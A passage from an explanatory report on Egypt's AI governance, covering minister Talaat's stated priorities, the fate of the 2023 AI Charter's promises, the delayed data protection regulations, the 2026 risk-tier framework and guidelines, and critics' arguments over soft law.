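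In Dubai in April 2025, Talaat said that Egypt wanted 36% of its citizens to use AI-supported tools within five years, and that language was one of the main factors in reaching that target. The government was therefore investing heavily in software that handles both standard Arabic and local dialects, and planned to add such tools to its Digital Egypt services platform. This reasoning is sound because official documents use standard Arabic, while people speak dialect at home. A farmer who asks about irrigation aloud may get no useful answer from a system trained only on formal text. Talaat added that people also needed the digital knowledge to use the tools.

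Computing power was a harder problem because of its price. In Paris he called for more global investment to meet the high cost of AI infrastructure and for more AI research in Africa and the Arab region. In Egypt, the plan was to let start-ups and small companies use computing capacity at the Applied Innovation Centre. Business Today Egypt's report does not say who should pay for the global investment or on what terms. Both matter a great deal to countries that do not want to depend on foreign suppliers.

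Talaat also wanted Arab and African countries to take common positions. Egypt chaired the Arab League's working group on AI and the African Union's, and he credited their work with a unified Arab vision for AI and the African Union's continental strategy. It is unclear whether Egypt still chaired the groups in 2025, because the Arabic report of his UNESCO speech uses the past tense while the English one describes Egypt as "leading" both. In Dubai he also credited the United Arab Emirates and the Arab League for the Arab strategy.

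On 27 August 2025, Talaat proposed an Arab Council of Ministers for Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies. The Arab League had endorsed the unified strategy and an ethics charter earlier that year, and he argued that Arab countries now needed an institution to coordinate their policies. A council of Arab communications ministers already existed, and he said it had been discussing AI and jobs since 2019. A separate body could give AI more attention and include countries' AI ministers, but it could also duplicate the existing council's work. Amwal Al Ghad's report does not mention any powers, budget or timetable for the proposed council, so it is hard to judge whether it would have had any practical effect.

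### The risks he named

Besides job losses, bias and unequal access, Talaat regularly named threats to personal data. In Paris he spoke of securing AI systems against data breaches. In an earlier conversation, recorded in the Wilson Center's *Egypt's Digital Future*, he said that the more people depend on digital services, the more they are "subject to cyber dangers". His example was Egyptians who had given their bank details to callers posing as bank employees. He was talking about digital life in general, but the example shows that he saw security as a matter of public awareness as well as technical defence. He also told EnterpriseAM that awareness was society's responsibility and "not just the government's".

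In April 2024 he also spoke about confronting the risks of AI, especially since the arrival of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The only specific concern in the magazine's summary is about jobs.

In the reported speeches and interviews, Talaat does not discuss loss of control (AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop), catastrophic misuse (such as help with building weapons), or state surveillance. His remark about AI "completely taking over" answered a question about employment, so it does not show his view on loss of control or misuse. When he described the protection of personal data to EnterpriseAM, he referred to public and private firms and did not mention the police or security agencies.

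This silence is weak evidence of his views. Most of the reports reduce a speech to a few paragraphs, and his remarks are missing for the Dubai roundtable on responsible AI and the Tokyo conversation, where such questions were most likely to come up. His silence on surveillance is somewhat stronger evidence than his silence on the other subjects, because the Charter his council issued also omits surveillance.

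## What became of the Charter's promises

By December 2026 the Charter was more than three and a half years old. Outsiders can at least partly check four of its promises: regular review of the text, certification of AI systems by regulators, impact assessments and ministry supervision for government projects, and reliance on existing law. The review seems to have produced nothing, the most important law became enforceable years late, and there is very little public evidence on the rest.

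### Review, certification and government projects

The Council labelled the Charter "v1.0" and expected to review it every year, with a public consultation before each revision. On that schedule, reviews were due in April 2024, 2025 and 2026, but no later version has been found. *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Strategies in Egypt*, a critical study published by the Egyptian rights group AFTE on 3 July 2026, still refers to version 1.0.

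AFTE wrote that, according to the Council, the Charter is due for review every two years, so the Council may have relaxed its timetable. Even on that schedule, a review was due in 2025. The Council may have reviewed the text and left it unchanged, in which case it did not have to consult the public.

The first visible step on certification came in March 2026. According to Middle East AI News' *Egypt publishes AI governance framework & GenAI guidelines*, the Council's new governance framework made the Software Engineering Competence Centre the technical conformity body, which checks systems against technical requirements, and left the rules for each field to that field's regulator. It is not known whether the centre has certified any AI system.

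The promise of impact assessments is the hardest to check. Ministries do not have to publish them, so the public record does not show how many, if any, they have completed.

There is indirect evidence on MCIT's supervision. Egyptian officials told the OECD that the money for the AI strategy had gone mainly to MCIT, and that other ministries had no clear mandate to contribute to AI projects. The OECD found that most AI development ran through MCIT's Applied Innovation Centre. MCIT therefore probably did oversee many government projects because it built them, which would mean it was checking its own work. The OECD suggested giving each ministry a budget and its own mandate, perhaps for one AI project. If Egypt does this, MCIT will have more projects from other ministries to supervise.

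### The OECD's review of 2024

OECD staff interviewed officials, academics and company representatives online in 2022 and on a mission to Egypt that November. They then compared Egyptian policy with each of the ten AI Principles, in the 2019 wording, and with practice in other countries. All the interviews took place before the Charter's launch in April 2023, so they could not show how it worked in practice. The OECD mainly assessed the Charter's text.

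That assessment was favourable. The OECD called the Charter the primary document setting out Egypt's commitment to the five values, and found guidelines that matched each of them. Its main reservation was about Egypt's 2020 Personal Data Protection Law, which the Charter relies on for consent and privacy. The government had not yet issued the executive regulations, the detailed rules needed to enforce the law, or set up the data protection authority that the law required. The OECD concluded that it was uncertain how the Charter's provisions on consent and privacy would work.

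The OECD made three recommendations on the Charter:

- **Guidance.** Egypt should give developers and users more detailed instructions for applying the Charter, including instructions for particular sectors.
- **Implementation.** It should put the Charter into practice and monitor its impact, for example by writing the values into enforceable laws, regulations and standards.
- **Engagement.** It could draw up a roadmap for involving universities, civil society and business.

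The OECD pointed to AI Verify, a toolkit from the Singapore government, as a model for the guidance. A company uses the software on its own computers to test its model and record its process checks, then receives a report it can show to others. Developers in Egypt had only the Charter's instruction to make systems "robust, secure, and safe", without a test to run or a report to show customers.

### The data protection law

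The 2020 law gave the responsible minister six months from its entry into force to issue the executive regulations. Talaat was that minister throughout the delay. He signed the regulations as Decree No. 816 of 2025, PPC Land's *Egypt finally implements data protection law after five year delay* reported. They were published on 1 November 2025 and took effect the next day, according to *As the Compliance Deadline Nears* (2026) by Masaar, an Egyptian technology and law group. PPC Land gives 10 November as the publication date, but Digital Policy Alert's *Executive Regulations of the Personal Data Protection Law* gives 1 November, as Masaar does.

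The regulations came more than five years after the law and two and a half years after the Charter. Until then, the Charter directed developers to a law that the state could not fully enforce. The reason for the delay is unclear.

Organisations then had a year, until 1 November 2026, to comply. The Personal Data Protection Centre now handles applications for the licences companies need to process personal data. It has also issued guidelines on subjects such as consent, privacy notices and direct marketing, according to *Egypt’s PDPL*, a briefing by the law firm CMS. At a panel discussion before the deadline, the Centre acknowledged that companies were having practical difficulties, for example in appointing data protection officers. It would still expect "substantive and good faith compliance" once the year was over, in the words of Mondaq's *Egypt personal data protection law new compliance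 developments*.

A serious flaw in the licensing system is that an application counts as rejected if the Centre does not answer in time, so a company that protects data well can lose out because the Centre is slow. The time limit is also unclear. Masaar found that the law gives the Centre 90 days to decide on a complete application, while the regulations give it 90 working days. For a complete application submitted on 1 July 2026, the limit would be 29 September under the law but, with a five-day working week, 4 November at the earliest under the regulations, three days after the deadline for compliance. It is also unclear how a request for more documents affects the time limit.

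By early December 2026 the grace period had been over for only five weeks, too short a time to judge whether the Centre will enforce the law. No fines or orders against companies have come to light. But a working statute and an authority now support the Charter's guidelines on personal data. Its guidelines on pilots, explainable models and displaced workers mostly fall outside data protection and remain voluntary.

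### The 2025 strategy and the documents of March 2026

The governance pillar of the 2025 AI strategy covers the legal, institutional and regulatory structures for AI. One of its central aims was a national governance framework, according to Digital Watch's *Egypt’s national AI strategy*. The Council published that framework on 14 March 2026, together with two sets of guidelines.

By the time the Council held the first meeting of its new term on 11 March, Talaat had been out of office for 31 days and Raafat Hindi had succeeded him as minister. The Council approved a plan for carrying out the strategy, with 56 indicators to monitor progress, and a governance programme for 2026 that includes guidelines on AI applications for children, according to the Egyptian Gazette's *Egypt advances AI strategy, digital governance* (2026). Documents of this scope would normally take longer than a month to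 write, so much of the work probably took place under Talaat.

The framework's main addition is a four-tier classification of AI systems by risk, which the Charter lacks. The table compares Middle East AI News's description of the tiers with the Charter.

| Tier | Systems | Requirement in the 2026 framework | The 2023 Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Those that pose an unacceptable risk to sovereignty or fundamental rights | Prohibition | No list of banned systems |
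| Orange | High-risk systems, including critical infrastructure and biometrics | A "dual check", with controls before and after deployment | Extra measures for "sensitive or mission-critical" systems, without a definition |
| Yellow | Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots and deepfakes | Transparency and labelling | A right to know when one is dealing with AI; nothing on deepfakes |
| Green | Standard software tools | A voluntary code of conduct | The same general guidelines as for other systems |

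The dual check combines a review of a system's ethical impact with a technical audit, according to the OECD database's entry on the *Guide to Egypt's National AI Governance Framework* (2026). The check partly fills the gap in the Charter's impact assessment, which has no question about human rights. Facial recognition is a form of biometrics, so under the framework a police force should put its cameras through an ethical review and an audit before using them.

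The *Egypt National Guidelines for Trustworthy and Responsible AI* (2026) are the closest thing to a successor to the Charter. Digital Policy Alert's *Egypt* records that the Egyptian Center for Responsible Artificial Intelligence prepared them for government bodies, companies and individuals, and that they cover AI systems from design to retirement. CADE's *Egypt publishes national guidelines for trustworthy and responsible AI* reports that the framework sets out what Egypt should regulate, while the guidelines give developers and compliance officers methods, metrics and checklists for putting this into practice. Organisations can also use the guidelines to assess their readiness for future regulation.

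These tools meet much of the OECD's request for detailed guidance. Sector-specific guidance is less advanced because the framework leaves sector compliance manuals to later documents. In February 2026, the International Science Council called the lack of clear ethical guidelines for AI in Egyptian science, especially in neurotechnology, "a large gap".

*Egypt's National Generative AI Guidelines* (2026) deal with technology the Charter does not name. They cover misinformation, deepfakes, privacy and hallucinations (false statements a model presents as fact). They also include specific advice for education, public information and synthetic media.

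None of the three documents is binding, according to their entries in the OECD's database. Middle East AI News describes the dual check as "mandatory" and expects enforcement measures to follow. The two descriptions are compatible if "mandatory" means required of any organisation that follows the framework. A company that ignores the framework would then face a penalty only if it also broke a law. The same applies to the "prohibited" systems in the red tier.

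The Council's open data policy has a similar weakness because, like the Charter, it came before the law it depends on. *Egypt Adopts First National Open Data Policy to Drive Digital Transformation* (Onyeagoro, 2025) reports that Talaat's Council adopted the policy in 2025 to open up non-sensitive government data, and that it took effect that August as a transitional measure until Egypt passes a data governance law. AFTE found that, under the accompanying strategy, agencies will not release data until that law and its executive regulations exist.

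### Draft AI laws

Egypt still had no general AI law when AFTE published its study in July 2026, though several drafts existed. Amira Saber, a member of parliament, proposed a 24-article bill in 2024. In August 2025 the head of the House of Representatives' communications committee said the government had prepared a draft, and AFTE said that work was still under way. The Council intends to draw on experience with the 2026 framework when writing a law. Until parliament passes one, the OECD's advice to turn the Charter's values into enforceable rules remains largely unfulfilled outside data protection.

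### Criticisms and the case for soft law

Egyptian officials told the OECD that they preferred soft law because Egypt's AI industry was young and complex rules might deter investors. Compliance would also cost start-ups relatively more than large companies, which have the staff and money to deal with regulation. The officials considered existing laws on privacy, data and consumer protection sufficient for the time being. They also wanted to educate policymakers and companies about trustworthy AI first, because they thought laws would not work well without that understanding.

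The argument about start-ups is a good one, and some of the government's critics share it. Masaar's *Sectoral Governance of AI as an Alternative to a Comprehensive Law* opposes a comprehensive AI law in Egypt's current circumstances. Masaar expects licences, paperwork and regular reviews to overburden start-ups and universities, favour large corporations and drive skilled people abroad. It also doubts that such a law would give people genuine protection.

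The lack of enforcement is the oldest criticism of the Charter. Aliah Yacoub of the Egyptian AI company Synapse Analytics raised the subject in 2023, soon after the launch. AFTE argues that Egypt needs concrete obligations so that people can seek redress and hold someone responsible. The government answers that existing laws already do this. That answer was weak in 2023, when the data law lacked its regulations, and it is better now. But if a bank's model wrongly rejects a loan application using accurate data that the customer agreed to share, the bank may still have complied with the data law. The customer would then have little beyond the Charter's unenforced guideline on challenging outcomes.

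AFTE also fears that human control will become a formality. An official who has to approve 500 recommendations a day will have under a minute for each and may accept them all. AFTE wants models that show how the person and the system each contribute to a decision. Egypt's first AI strategy included a simple model in which AI could, for example, run traffic lights by itself but only make recommendations on credit ratings. The Charter has one rule on human control for all systems. The government can reply that the 2026 framework concentrates checks on high-risk systems without burdening the rest. That approach is reasonable if organisations follow it voluntarily.

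AFTE objects that the Charter accepts job losses when a project's benefits outweigh them, which could widen inequality. Officials could answer that light regulation helps young companies grow and hire. Neither side offers evidence on the net effect in Egypt. AFTE also reads the Charter as requiring owners to find new jobs for displaced workers, which is more than the English text requires.

AFTE most strongly criticizes the state's own use of AI. The 2025 strategy extends AI to the courts, where it would provide legal assistance during trials and assess cases based on the law and earlier rulings. The government also plans to use AI to gauge public opinion, which AFTE fears could become a means of surveillance. AFTE wants a gradual approach, with the effects on human rights assessed before each use.

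The case for soft law is weak for courts and ministries, because it rests on protecting investment and small companies. Binding rules there would impose few costs on private companies, apart from those that supply the systems. Egyptian courts already use the speech-to-text program that Talaat promoted. Masaar's *'Wasl' Newsletter* (2026) presented a legal paper in November on defendants' safeguards in remote criminal hearings, including the review of records that digital tools produce.

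AFTE also complains that officials consulted companies, technical experts and international bodies but left out parliament and civil society. The fact that the industry is young doesn't justify excluding them, and the OECD also recommended involving civil society more. But the complaint is somewhat overstated, because civil society groups took part in UNESCO's early 2025 consultation on Egypt's AI readiness.

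AFTE's study relies on documents and uses the EU's AI Act as its main benchmark, so it is good evidence of what the Egyptian texts lack but weaker evidence of how ministries and companies behave. The comparison with the EU is still useful for showing the order in which the rules were introduced. The EU adopted its general data protection law in 2016, eight years before the AI Act, while Egypt issued its AI charter before making its data law enforceable.

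### The readiness rankings

One purpose of the Charter was to show investors and ranking bodies that Egypt was ready for responsible AI. Middle East AI News reported that Egypt came first in Africa and 51st of 195 countries in the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index by the consultancy Oxford Insights, up 14 places from 2024 and 60 from 2019. A conflicting figure, 41st of 188, is also in circulation, so the overall rank is uncertain.

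Egypt also scored 100 out of 100 for policy capacity, which only the United Kingdom, Serbia and Australia matched. This suggests that at least one ranking body noticed the government's signal, though the Charter was only one of several policies that could have contributed to the score.

Egypt's score of 100 for policy capacity measures the government's ability to make AI policy, not whether hospitals, call centres or anyone else follows the Charter. Egypt could have received the same score even if every ministry had skipped its impact assessments. Its overall rank of 51st also suggests that policy is ahead of other areas, because a country with full marks for policy can only rank that low if it scores much lower elsewhere. In the year Egypt received the score, its data protection law had no executive regulations until November.

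The Charter's effect on investors is harder to establish. The OECD ranked Egypt second in Africa for venture capital investment in AI in 2022, but that was the year before the Charter. Later growth would not by itself prove that the Charter attracted investors, since the value of the Egyptian pound, the supply of engineers and the worldwide AI boom also affect investment.
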